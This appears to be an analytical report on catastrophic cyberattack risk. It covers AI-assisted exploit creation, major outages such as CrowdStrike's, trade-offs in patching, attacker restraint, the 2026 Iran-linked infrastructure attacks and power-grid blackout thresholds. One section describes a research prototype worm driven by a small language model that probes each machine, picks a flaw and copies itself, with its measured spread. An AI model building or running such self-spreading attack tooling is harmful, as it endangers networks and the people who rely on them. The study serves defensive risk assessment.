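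Halstead and Righetti conclude that AI developers should test whether their models can create elite exploits and consider safeguards if they can. The median respondents thought that refusals and controlled access would reduce the risk, and that a four-month head start for defenders would too, but they disagreed about how much. The study's summary gives median forecasts for the AI scenario of 2029 among superforecasters and 2031 among experts. Both were made before Claude Mythos Preview and now look late. None of the exploits that Anthropic has described has all four features of an elite exploit, but Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that a freely available model at Mythos Preview's level, without safeguards, would meet their threshold.

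### A worm that adapts to each computer

In June 2026, a team led by University of Toronto researchers described a worm that doesn't need one shared flaw to spread (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Their prototype uses a small open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run. While a traditional worm carries a fixed attack, the prototype examines each computer it reaches, chooses a weakness to try and copies itself if the attempt succeeds. Captured computers with graphics processors run the model for less powerful ones, so the attacker pays nothing for the extra computing power and no AI company can cut off access.

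The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 varied machines, each with at least one known weakness. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, across 15 week-long runs, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. It also used public security notices to exploit flaws disclosed after its AI model was trained, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. The main runs used a shared pool of processors instead of those on captured machines. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in 68.8% of its attempts to set up its own copy of the model on a captured machine.

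The conditions were easy for the worm because the network had no internal barriers or active defenders. Guan and colleagues say that even basic separation between parts of the network would have substantially limited the spread. The worm was also slow, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. It took about five days to reach half the network, doubling roughly every 30 hours, compared with every 1.2 hours for WannaCry. That would give defenders more time to react, though faster hardware would shorten it. But the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and a criminal would probably add one.

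The experiment is good evidence that a worm can spread through a poorly protected network even if the machines don't all share a flaw. It is much weaker evidence that such a worm could cross the internet and harm thousands of organisations. If it could, the common cause of the harm would be the worm's ability to find weaknesses, combined with habits that many organisations share, such as patching late and reusing passwords. Patching one flaw would close only one route, and the variety of operating systems that Geer and his co-authors wanted would offer less protection. Halstead and Righetti exclude worms that change their methods after release, but accept that such worms might become dangerous before AI can produce elite exploits. Their estimates therefore leave out a potentially important part of the risk.

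### Faster discovery and AI-written code

AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws that many organisations share. If they use similar models, they may find the same flaws, and each patch would then disable an attacker's exploit. Different instructions and tools could reduce that overlap.

The danger is probably greatest between a patch's release and its installation, because attackers can use the patch to work out what the flaw was. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos Preview wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recent Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. They think users of popular software install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. If 400 million computers share a flaw and 90% have the patch, 40 million remain exposed, more than 170 times as many as WannaCry infected in its first seven hours. Halstead and Righetti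 therefore expect better AI to increase the risk from worms for up to about three months after a model's release. The longer-term effect is unclear, but defenders could start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as developers replace old software with versions that AI has already checked.

AI could also create new shared flaws. If thousands of companies write programs with the same few models, and one model often makes the same mistake in code that checks passwords, the mistake could appear in programs that have no code in common. Microsoft could fix Windows for everyone with a single patch, but no supplier could do that for these programs. A traditional worm would struggle to exploit a mistake that took a slightly different form in each program, though an adaptive worm might manage it. AI might also reduce shared flaws, by making it cheaper for companies to write their own code instead of relying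 on the same free components. Nobody knows yet which effect will be larger.

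## Can defences that reduce everyday attacks make a catastrophe more likely?

A defence that many organisations share can protect each of them from ordinary attackers and still make a very large event more likely, because they all depend on one supplier. Microsoft, for example, can repair Windows everywhere through its update system, but a mistake in an update could also break Windows everywhere. A widely used security program or a cloud company's filter against malicious traffic carries the same risk. Whether such a defence makes a very large event more likely overall depends on how many large attacks it also prevents.

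### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose program, Falcon, watches computers for signs of an intrusion. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where malicious software can't easily switch it off. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while a fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program. CrowdStrike often sends Falcon small files that describe new attack techniques, so that customers don't have to wait for a new version of the program.

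On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's own analysis explains the failure as follows:

1. The template for one type of check listed 21 values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.
2. Earlier files accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon never looked for it.
3. The new file required a particular 21st value. Falcon read past the end of its list into memory that it should not have read, and Windows crashed.
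4. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it also assumed that there would be 21 values.

Many computers loaded the same file when they restarted, and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. They made up less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Fortune (2024) reported that the German airline Eurowings cancelled domestic flights and asked passengers to take the train. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its costs at $500 million.

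Withdrawing the file didn't repair most of the computers that had already crashed. Technicians often had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. Disk encryption, which protects the data on a stolen laptop, slowed this work because each encrypted computer needed its own recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had also crashed. Six days after the outage, more than 97% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

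The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The catalogue that Henderson and colleagues used gives about $1.7 billion for the whole event. Both figures are above a $1 billion threshold for a cyber catastrophe but below $10 billion.

On average, a defence like Falcon could easily be worth such an accident. One $5.4 billion failure every ten years costs $540 million a year. If businesses lose about $200 billion a year to cybercrime, as Lukosiute and colleagues estimate, the defence would only have to prevent another 0.3% of those losses to cover that cost.

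The worst case is more worrying, because the faulty file left the data on the computers intact, whereas an attacker who controlled the same update system could have sent out software that wiped the disks. The file crashed about 13 times as many computers as NotPetya infected, yet probably did less damage. Multiplying NotPetya's measured damage of $9.1 billion by 13 gives almost $120 billion. That is only a rough guide, since damage need not rise in proportion to the number of computers, but it shows how a defence that accidentally caused a few billion dollars of damage could be used for a much larger attack.

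### The outages of November 2026

McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, repeats former New York Times reporter Nicole Perlroth's list of four American disruptions in six days. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November, air traffic stopped on the 13th, several banks had problems on the 16th, and the classified internal network of the NSA failed on the 17th.

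Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told members of Congress that a rush to install fixes for flaws found by AI had caused the outages. This claim comes from three anonymous sources who spoke to The Washington Sun, and The Next Web had not verified it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Administration officials said that the outages were unconnected. Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack, and blamed new technology running on very old systems (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio also denied that the country was under "systemic attack" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter*).

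Microsoft has published the most detailed explanation. In July it updated the gateway servers that connect users to its online services. The update contained a defect that could make a server freeze under heavy load, but Microsoft had tested it on weaker hardware, where the problem was less severe. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. On 12 November the servers received extra traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, while some capacity was out of use. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when one server froze, its traffic moved to the next, which had the same defect and froze as well. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

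The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists its security product, Defender, among the affected services. A customer who buys email and security from one supplier can therefore lose some of each at the same time.

The air traffic failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November and affected 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted about 12,462 cancellations, not all directly caused by the stoppage, and found no sign of an attack. The network contractor, L3Harris (2026), traced the failure to two types of router that didn't work together properly. A recent change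 from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse, and a flood of messages overwhelmed the network.

Neither explanation supports the story about rushed fixes. The air traffic contractor mentions no security patch, and Microsoft's defect was months old. The defect dates from the month when Microsoft fixed a then-record 570 security flaws, as CyberWire reported, but Microsoft doesn't connect the two in its explanation. The story may still be true of the banks or the NSA, because less is public about their outages. However, the fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (Crosscheck, 2026) finds that official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it.

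The pressure to install fixes quickly is better established. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. ProPublica reports that Microsoft has prioritised the most dangerous of the many flaws that Mythos found. It also reports that in June the intelligence agencies of five countries warned that adversaries would have models similar to Mythos within months. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some patches for AI-found flaws have caused system failures. Releasing eight times as many fixes leaves less time to test each one, although outages need not increase eightfold, because Microsoft releases most of the fixes together.

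### Does concentration cancel the benefit of better protection?

Before any of these outages, Forscey, Bateman and colleagues (2022) at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in *Systemic Cyber Risk* that improvements in individual defence "have been offset by a heightened risk of systemwide events". Organisations have more tools to protect themselves, but whole sectors rely on the same few products and services. This reliance allows both common-mode failures and chain reactions, in which one supplier's failure stops its customers from serving their own. In May 2026 the IMF also warned about correlated failures, in which many institutions fail together.

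Failures at large suppliers are easy to find. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reported that a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 interrupted ChatGPT and the shopping platform Shopify after a configuration file grew too large and crashed the internet company's software. The file belonged to a system for detecting bots, so this too was a defence that failed. In July 2026, a bad network update disabled a product that Google sells to keep customers running when one of its data-centre zones fails. The outage lasted nearly 12 hours, according to The Stack.

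These cases show that shared services fail, but not that the extra risk offsets the extra protection. Forscey and colleagues assert that it does without measuring either, and they acknowledge that large cyber events have so far been mostly manageable. The answer also depends on how harm is measured. The CrowdStrike calculation suggests that expected annual harm can fall even if large accidents become more common. The Carnegie argument is stronger as a claim about the probability that harm exceeds a high threshold, but there is almost no data on events that large.

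In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee give a theoretical analysis of a group of AI agents built on the same underlying model. Adding more agents doesn't reduce the risk from a fault they share, just as adding more firms doesn't help if they all run the same flawed program. A bad update is one such fault. A deliberate attack can be worse, because the attacker's possible gain grows with the number of agents while the cost of finding one flaw may stay the same.

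The same reasoning applies to defence. If a hundred security products use one AI model to decide which files are dangerous, a file that the model wrongly classifies as safe could get past all of them. But Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and didn't calibrate them to real systems. Their finding that monitoring can't replace prevention concerns irreversible harm, whereas many actual failures, including CrowdStrike's, are reversible. The finding also depends on the assumption that no review can intercept the harmful action.

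### When central patching makes the tail lighter or heavier

The best argument against the Carnegie claim is that central patching also prevents catastrophes, by removing the shared flaws that worms need. Without central patching, WannaCry would probably have had many more victims.

In the invented example below, central patching cuts the annual chance of a very damaging worm by three quarters, but it adds the risks that the supplier will send out a faulty update and that an attacker will take over the update system.

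| Cause | Over $10 billion, without central patching | Over $10 billion, with it | Over $100 billion, without it | Over $100 billion, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 4% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Faulty update | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Hijacked update | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Total (approximate) | 4% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

In this example, central patching makes a $10 billion event less likely but a $100 billion event more likely. Faulty updates can cause a $10 billion event but not a $100 billion one, because most of the damage ends when technicians restore the computers. The effect on the risk of a $100 billion event depends on the chance of hijacking. If that chance were 0.2% instead of 0.4%, central patching would reduce the risk of both events.

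Nobody knows the chance of a hijacking on that scale, but saboteurs, spies and extortionists have all carried out smaller ones. Saboteurs used one to launch NotPetya. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden a backdoor in software updates from SolarWinds that about 18,000 customers had installed. In 2021 a criminal group exploited a management tool made by Kaseya and infected between 800 and 1,500 businesses, according to Forscey and colleagues.

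Central patching is most likely to make a catastrophe less likely where computers are already exposed to the internet, worms are a serious threat, and the supplier guards its update system well. It could increase the risk for a factory controller that has no outside connection. A worm would struggle to reach that controller anyway, so connecting it to an automatic update service would remove little risk and give an attacker a new way in.

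Fast patching is more valuable when attackers can use AI to turn a patch into an exploit within an hour. But AI may also make attackers better at breaking into the suppliers that distribute patches, which would make fast patching riskier.

### Staged updates

A supplier can send an update to a small share of computers, check that they still work, and then send it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to only 1% of the same computers for the first two hours, the file would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. Customers could already delay new versions of Falcon, but not these files. CrowdStrike has since started releasing the files in stages as well.

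Releasing updates in stages delays protection for most computers. Suppose a supplier protects 10 million computers and holds each update back from 90% of them for a day. Each of those computers has a one in 100,000 chance of a $10,000 break-in that day. One delayed update then causes about 90 break-ins, and 100 such updates a year cost $90 million. A $5 billion outage every ten years would cost an average of $500 million a year, so the delays are worthwhile if they prevent at least a fifth of that loss.

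If AI made break-ins ten times as likely during the wait, the annual cost would be $900 million, and a day's delay would do more harm than good on average. A two-hour delay would cost only $75 million and would still have caught the CrowdStrike fault. The harm from waiting varies greatly between flaws. SANS, a security training organisation, describes attackers using an exploit for a SharePoint flaw within 24 hours of its publication. But Microsoft had released the patch in July and the attacks were reported in August, so delaying the patch by a day would have done no harm in that case.

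Staging can't catch every fault. Microsoft's July update worked everywhere until an unusual combination of conditions arose in November. By then too much time had passed for the company's normal methods to reverse the change quickly. A patient attacker can also design a hijacked update to get through the test period. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation.

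### Several suppliers

Using more than one supplier limits how many organisations a single failure can reach but, as with operating systems, makes a partial failure more likely. Using different suppliers in different organisations avoids some of the disadvantages of using several within one. If three hospitals in a city each use a different security program, staff at each hospital have only one to learn, and a faulty update to one program leaves the other two hospitals able to take patients.

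Everyday security can still suffer. A smaller supplier sees fewer attacks and may have fewer people to respond to them. Organisations that exchange data must also make different products work together, which was the difficulty with the FAA's two types of router. The three security programs may also not be independent if they run on the same cloud service or use the same AI model.

An organisation that chooses the best product for itself has little reason to consider what happens if everyone else chooses it too. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, organisations spend too little on preventing shared failures because others bear part of the losses. This is a reason for regulators to limit how many organisations rely on the same product, but a rule that forces hospitals to use a much weaker product could cause more harm through ordinary ransomware than it prevents from shared failures.

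### Manual fallback

A manual fallback can make a failure less severe, though not less likely. Hospitals can keep paper forms and offline copies of patient records, and a water company can train staff to operate its pumps by hand. Stopping safely is another fallback. According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the agency halted departures "out of an abundance of caution". It accepted thousands of cancellations rather than risk a greater danger in the air.

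A fallback is useless if it depends on the system that has failed. When a maintenance error disconnected Facebook's data centres in October 2021, the same network failure kept engineers from reaching the equipment, even in person. Companies can prepare for this with separate communications, printed recovery keys and emergency accounts that work when the normal login system is down. But a thief can steal a printed key, and an intruder who finds an emergency account may get past the checks that stop everyday attacks. Staff have to secure these fallbacks, monitor their use and practise with them regularly, which leaves less time for patching and other routine security work.

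## Why have capable attackers rarely tried to cause mass destruction?

A catastrophe requires both weak defences and an attacker who intends destruction or at least accepts it, and the most capable attackers have mostly held back. Several states can probably damage another country's power, water or communications on a large scale, yet none is known to have tried to cause $100 billion of damage through cyberattacks alone. Criminal gangs break into hospitals and fuel companies every year, but they do it to extort money. Some terrorist groups would welcome mass casualties but have never acquired the skills to cause them with a cyberattack.

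### States

A government that blacks out a rival's cities has to expect retaliation, which could include missile strikes or sanctions. It can't count on staying anonymous or predict how far the rival will go.

Secret access to a rival's infrastructure is also worth keeping for a war. In February 2024 US agencies reported that the Chinese campaign Volt Typhoon had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The intruders were hard to notice because they used tools already on the networks, and many of their targets held little of interest to a spy. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology in a major crisis or war. The Washington Post's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) says that in late 2022 Microsoft detected a break-in at a water system in Guam, which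 US intelligence agencies later attributed to China. Guam has large American bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan.

Attackers tend to lose such access once they use it, because defenders then look for similar intrusions and remove them. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's cyber security agency, writes in the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* (2025) that American officials think China could launch devastating attacks on US infrastructure. The officials consider such attacks unlikely outside a serious escalation, most probably over Taiwan.

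This kind of restraint depends on peace. Volt Typhoon added a handful of intrusions to incident counts and almost nothing to recorded losses, but the danger it poses in a given year depends largely on the chance of war, which cyber statistics don't measure.

### Criminals

Extortionists need victims who can still pay, and they need to avoid becoming a priority for the police. A gang called DarkSide became a priority in May 2021, when its ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline. The company shut its pipeline for several days, and petrol stations across the south-eastern United States ran dry. DarkSide said in a statement that "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society," and promised to vet its partners' targets in future. Within about a week it announced that it had lost control of its servers and was closing, and large criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware.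 In June the US Department of Justice recovered about half the value of the ransom.

The lesson didn't last. The FBI has linked many of the developers and money launderers behind a later gang, BlackCat, to DarkSide, and BlackCat's ransomware hit Change Healthcare in 2024. Some gangs evidently also accept that their attacks cause deaths. Ciaran Martin cites a University of Minnesota study that estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed 42 to 67 patients insured by Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021.

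Criminals avoid bankrupting their victims and attracting too much attention, but this doesn't mean they avoid harm in general. They can also misjudge, as North Korea apparently did with WannaCry, which caused far more damage than it earned.

### Terrorists

According to Ciaran Martin, nihilistic terrorist groups have long wanted powerful cyber weapons but have never managed to get them. A destructive operation takes years of preparation and a team with varied skills, and a group in hiding struggles to recruit and keep such a team. Guns, vehicles and home-made bombs are easier to use and kill more reliably.

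That second reason matters for forecasts about AI. An AI model that supplies the skill would remove the obstacle if skill were all that terrorists lacked, but many of them may ignore it if they also prefer bombs. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a difficult case for the view that no group has both the intent and the skill. It killed commuters with nerve gas in 1995, and in 2000 police found that computer firms connected to the cult had written software for about ten government agencies. No sabotage through that software came to light. One group's choices don't show what others would do, but Aum had members who could program and a record of mass murder, and the attack it is known for was chemical.

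### Are cyberattacks a poor way to win anything?

Several scholars think attackers hold back because cyberattacks achieve less than people imagine. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid follows the Prussian theorist Clausewitz in defining an act of war as potentially violent, a means to an end, and political in purpose. Rid found no cyberattack that met all three conditions, and classed the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion. His definition helps correct loose talk of war, but it doesn't limit how much damage an attack short of war can do. A program that wiped the computers of 10,000 companies could cost $100 billion and still count as sabotage.

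Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) argues that people are vulnerable to countless attacks that nobody carries out, because the attacker would gain nothing. The harm from a cyberattack is usually temporary, so a state that wants a lasting gain has to follow it with something else, typically military force. Threatening a cyberattack also works badly, because a government that wants to convince a rival it can switch off the rival's power grid has to reveal something about how, and the rival can then repair the flaw. Gartzke therefore expects cyberattacks to accompany conventional force and mostly benefit states that are already strong.

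The argument applies to attackers who want concessions or territory, but hardly to a group that wants destruction for its own sake.

Lennart Maschmeyer (2021) argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that attackers face a practical constraint, because making an operation faster, more intense or better controlled usually means giving up some of the other two qualities. An attacker who hurries makes mistakes or settles for easy targets. An attacker who wants severe effects needs time to learn how the target works, and runs a greater risk that the operation will be discovered or will spread out of control. Maschmeyer examined five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that these trade-offs limited the strategic value of all five. NotPetya, for instance, was severe, but it also harmed companies far from Ukraine.

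AI could loosen the trade-off by shortening the time it takes to study a target. Some attackers also face only part of the trade-off, because a group that wants as much damage as possible can give up control. Control matters more to a government that wants to hurt one enemy without starting a wider war. Maschmeyer's findings are therefore good evidence about states but probably understate the risk from other attackers.

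### Ciaran Martin's equilibrium

Ciaran Martin combines motive, skill and defence in what he calls the Digital Security Equilibrium. It has three parts:

1. People don't hand human safety over entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, crews used backup communications and manual flying, and every plane already in the air landed safely.
2. Only a few actors have the most destructive capabilities, and those actors weigh the consequences before using them.
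3. Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Both, for example, scan the internet for unpatched networks.

The first part explains why there have been few deaths better than it explains why very large financial losses have been rare. Grounded planes cost a great deal of money, as they did again in the US air traffic failure of November 2026.

Even with AI, he thinks societies can choose to preserve the first part, and the third should hold if the cybersecurity industry keeps up. The second worries him most, because AI makes attacks cheaper and easier, and the caution of China, Iran or Russia is unlikely to extend to new actors. He compares this with Pegasus, a phone-spying tool that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to a wide range of buyers, giving them a capability that normally only leading states would have had. Pegasus shows that powerful tools can spread, but because it only steals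 information, it doesn't show whether buyers would use destructive ones.

### A short and modest record

Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher who studies insurance for cyber catastrophes, counts 21 such events since 1998 in *Surprising stats* (2024), with combined losses of about $310 billion after inflation. Natural disasters cost about as much in 2024 alone. Many of the costliest cyber events were email worms of the early 2000s, whose published losses are rough estimates. One reason for the modest totals, Johansmeyer suggests in *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* (2023), is that owners can often restore a disabled system fairly quickly, while a bombed power station has to be rebuilt.

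John Halstead, co-author of the GovAI study of worms, draws a similar conclusion from past attacks. In *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, published in Transformer in about September 2025, he notes that NotPetya may have been the costliest cyberattack in history and that very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. He also thought that attacking the most secure systems would require AI with close to human-level general intelligence. In the same article, the security expert Bruce Schneier described AI's results at breaking into networks as "not great". Models have improved enormously since then, and Mythos Preview's takeover of a simulated corporate network has made Schneier's judgement out of date, though Halstead's point about past damage still holds.

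The philosopher Carissa Véliz replies in the Transformer article that the situation has no precedent and therefore no database, so people may feel safer than they are. The low base rate comes from a period when few actors could cause a catastrophe. It is a sensible starting point for estimating next year's risk if the number of such actors stays about the same. If AI increases that number quickly, the past rate becomes a less useful guide because it describes a different population of actors.

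### Actors, attempts and success

A simple model separates the factors:

successful attacks per year = number of actors × chance that each makes an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Take a threshold of $100 billion and the following invented numbers.

| | Actors | Chance of an attempt per year | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable states | 5 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.0025 (0.25%) |
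| Hostile groups, before AI | 200 | 5% | 0.001% | 0.0001 (0.01%) |
| Hostile groups, with AI | 200 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01 (1%) |

For numbers this small, the last column is almost the same as the exceedance probability at $100 billion. Before AI, the total is 0.26%, or one catastrophe in about 385 years, nearly all from states. AI then makes the groups a hundred times more likely to succeed, though 999 out of 1,000 of their attempts still fail. This raises their contribution to 1% and the total to 1.25%, or one catastrophe in 80 years.

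The groups in this calculation make about ten attempts a year both before and after AI, too few to noticeably affect the incident rate. The calculation does not involve ordinary crime.

The state figure is small only because each state's chance of making an attempt is 0.1%. If one of the five states went to war and its chance rose to 10%, that state alone would contribute 5% a year, five times as much as all 200 groups with AI. Over the next few years, the outbreak of a war could therefore affect the risk more than a new AI model does.

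Estimates of willingness are also very uncertain, as the survey on worms showed, and the factors can affect each other. A group that sees a realistic chance of success may try more often. If AI also doubled the groups' attempts, their share would be 2%. Better defences would have the opposite effect. The model also leaves out unintended catastrophes, such as a criminal's worm that spreads too far.

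### The attacks of 2026

The United States has been at war with Iran since 28 February 2026, so the past year tests how a hostile state with some cyber skill behaves when it has an obvious motive. Attacks on American infrastructure began in March. According to TechRadar, a federal advisory reported disruption and financial loss in a few cases.

The largest wave of attacks came in late July. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that an operator in the small city of Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the water treatment plant had stopped. The attackers hit more than 30 water systems in that state. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the national total at at least 12 states and 100 municipalities. Kovacs (2026), in *CISA*, gives a similar count from the US government's cybersecurity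 agency.

The attackers looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. An intelligence chief at the security firm Dragos told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that small utilities with default passwords were "very low-hanging fruit". *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and that officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. TechRadar reports that trained staff in Minnesota ended the brief outages by hand. It also mentions an American strike near the Strait of Hormuz that destroyed a water facility and cut off more than 20,000 people. This comparison supports Gartzke, since a bomb did more lasting harm to a water supply than a campaign against 100 municipalities.

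Most observers blamed Iran, with varying confidence. A group called CyberAv3ngers, which researchers link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed responsibility. CSIS called Iran the likely culprit but noted that the US government hadn't confirmed it. CyberScoop later wrote that the government had blamed Iran. Schneier (2026) recounts in *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* that President Trump blamed Minnesota's own government for incompetence.

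Also in July, a small British power plant went offline for four days after a cyberattack. The Telegraph blamed Iran-linked hackers, according to *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026). Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same actor was behind the British and American attacks. Although nobody lost power, he called the shutdown a "major escalation" in *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026), because an intruder who reached the controls of a turbine or boiler could endanger people.

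In October, attackers remotely switched refrigeration units in French supermarkets to defrost, spoiling fresh food. The sabotage hit roughly 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and somewhat under 100 Coopérative U shops, according to *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026). The hackers were still unidentified on 2 November, according to *Γαλλία* (Παναγιωτοπούλου, 2026). *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) links to a more recent story in which France attributes the attacks to Iran-backed groups.

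AI played a smaller part in these incidents than some headlines imply. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the freezer sabotage was not an AI attack. The attackers had exploited outdated equipment that had default passwords and was connected directly to the internet. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) describes the best evidence of AI use, an advisory that the NSA, the FBI and other agencies issued on 19 August. Unidentified hackers were using AI-written scripts against a Siemens controller common in water, energy and farming. The agencies thought the hackers aimed to study the targets and prepare for later disruption. As reported, the advisory doesn't establish that anyone used AI in the July attacks on water systems.

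Still, AI seems to be weakening the barrier that has kept less skilled attackers out. Mueller told Sabin that attackers once had to buy a controller or read its manuals before they could attack it, and that AI now saves them much of that work. But getting into a controller is an early step, and a script that does it is far from enough to cause $100 billion of damage.

### Restraint or lack of ability?

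The effects may have been small because the attackers were unable to do more, not because they held back. They reached many places quickly by choosing the easiest targets, and the effects were slight, much as Maschmeyer would predict. *Iranian Cyber Sabotage Is Targeting US Water Systems* (2026), from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, argues that the attackers designed the campaign to physically sabotage a vital civilian service. CSIS suggests they may have been opportunistic instead. Both readings fit a group that wanted to do harm and attacked whatever was exposed.

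If the attackers lacked ability, the outcome is less comforting, because AI can supply it. On 4 December Geller reported a new CyberAv3ngers campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. According to the security firm Palo Alto Networks, the hackers have already moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes. These safety computers are part of the layer of protection that Ciaran Martin's first condition relies on.

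Russia's behaviour is another reason not to rely too heavily on state restraint. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) reports that Britain and EU members blamed Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025. Russia and Poland were not at war, yet 500,000 people could have lost electricity in winter if the attack had succeeded. States have evidently become willing to disrupt civilian services in other countries, and any restraint they still show is in how much harm they cause.

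Horne expects Britain to face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, possibly including AI-powered ransomware. One successful extortion at a water company would fulfil that forecast. Switzerland has already confirmed AI-assisted break-ins at two infrastructure operators, without a catastrophe. Horne's forecast is therefore a reason to expect more frequent attacks on infrastructure, but he does not estimate how likely a very large one is.

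### Would restraint survive if many more actors could attack?

There is a decent case that this restraint would continue as AI improves. According to ABC News, the NCSC expects states and criminals to use AI mainly to improve and scale up existing methods. Better tools wouldn't by themselves change what attackers want. Criminals will still want to be paid, states will still fear retaliation, and terrorists may still prefer explosives. Iran had about as strong a motive as a state can have in 2026, yet after months of attacks, the effects on Americans had mostly been limited to notices to boil their water.

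This case rests on only a handful of capable actors. Suppose five states have been able to cause a $100 billion catastrophe for the past 20 years, and none has. That makes 100 state-years without one. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on each state's chance of causing such a catastrophe is about 3% a year. If AI gave the same ability to 200 equally restrained actors, the record couldn't rule out an average of six catastrophes a year.

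Six is an upper limit and surely far too high as a forecast. But even under the model's much lower figures, where each actor has a 0.1% chance per year of attempting an attack and a 50% chance of succeeding, 200 actors would cause a catastrophe about once every ten years, compared with once every 400 years for five actors. The newcomers would probably also be less cautious than governments, since some would have no territory or economy to protect.

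Retaliation and sanctions make an attempt less likely, and they work best on states. In August the US Treasury sanctioned several Iranian government hackers and said some of them put their own profits before their employer's operations (Greig's report lists thefts of cryptocurrency). Hackers like these have money to lose. Governments have little influence over whether a group without money to lose decides to attack, so they would have to rely on keeping its chance of success low.

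## What would a catastrophic attack on a power grid require, and what could AI add?

The power grid is a common example in arguments about catastrophic cyberattacks because hospitals, water pumps, payment systems and telephones all need electricity. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimates what an attacker would have to achieve to cause $100 billion in damage and asks where AI could help them.

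### How large a blackout would cost $100 billion?

Van der Merwe estimates that such an attack would have to leave around 100 million people, nearly a third of the US population, without power for roughly a week. That is 700 million person-days without electricity, at an average cost of about $143 each. The US economy produces roughly $250 per person per day, so the estimate implies that the affected area would lose a little over half of its normal output. This seems reasonable, since some businesses have generators and others can catch up later.

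Recorded cyberattacks on grids have been far smaller than a catastrophic attack would be. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 customers in three regions of Ukraine, and staff took about six hours to restore it by hand, according to Cyber Escalation Atlas' *Ukraine Power Grid Attack (2015)*. A year later an attack blacked out a fifth of Kyiv for about an hour. UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024) calls this the first known blackout caused by malware designed to attack a grid autonomously. In 2022 Russia tried again, combining malware with physical attacks. Its missiles and drones did far more harm than its hackers, and by the end of that year rolling blackouts were common in Ukraine.

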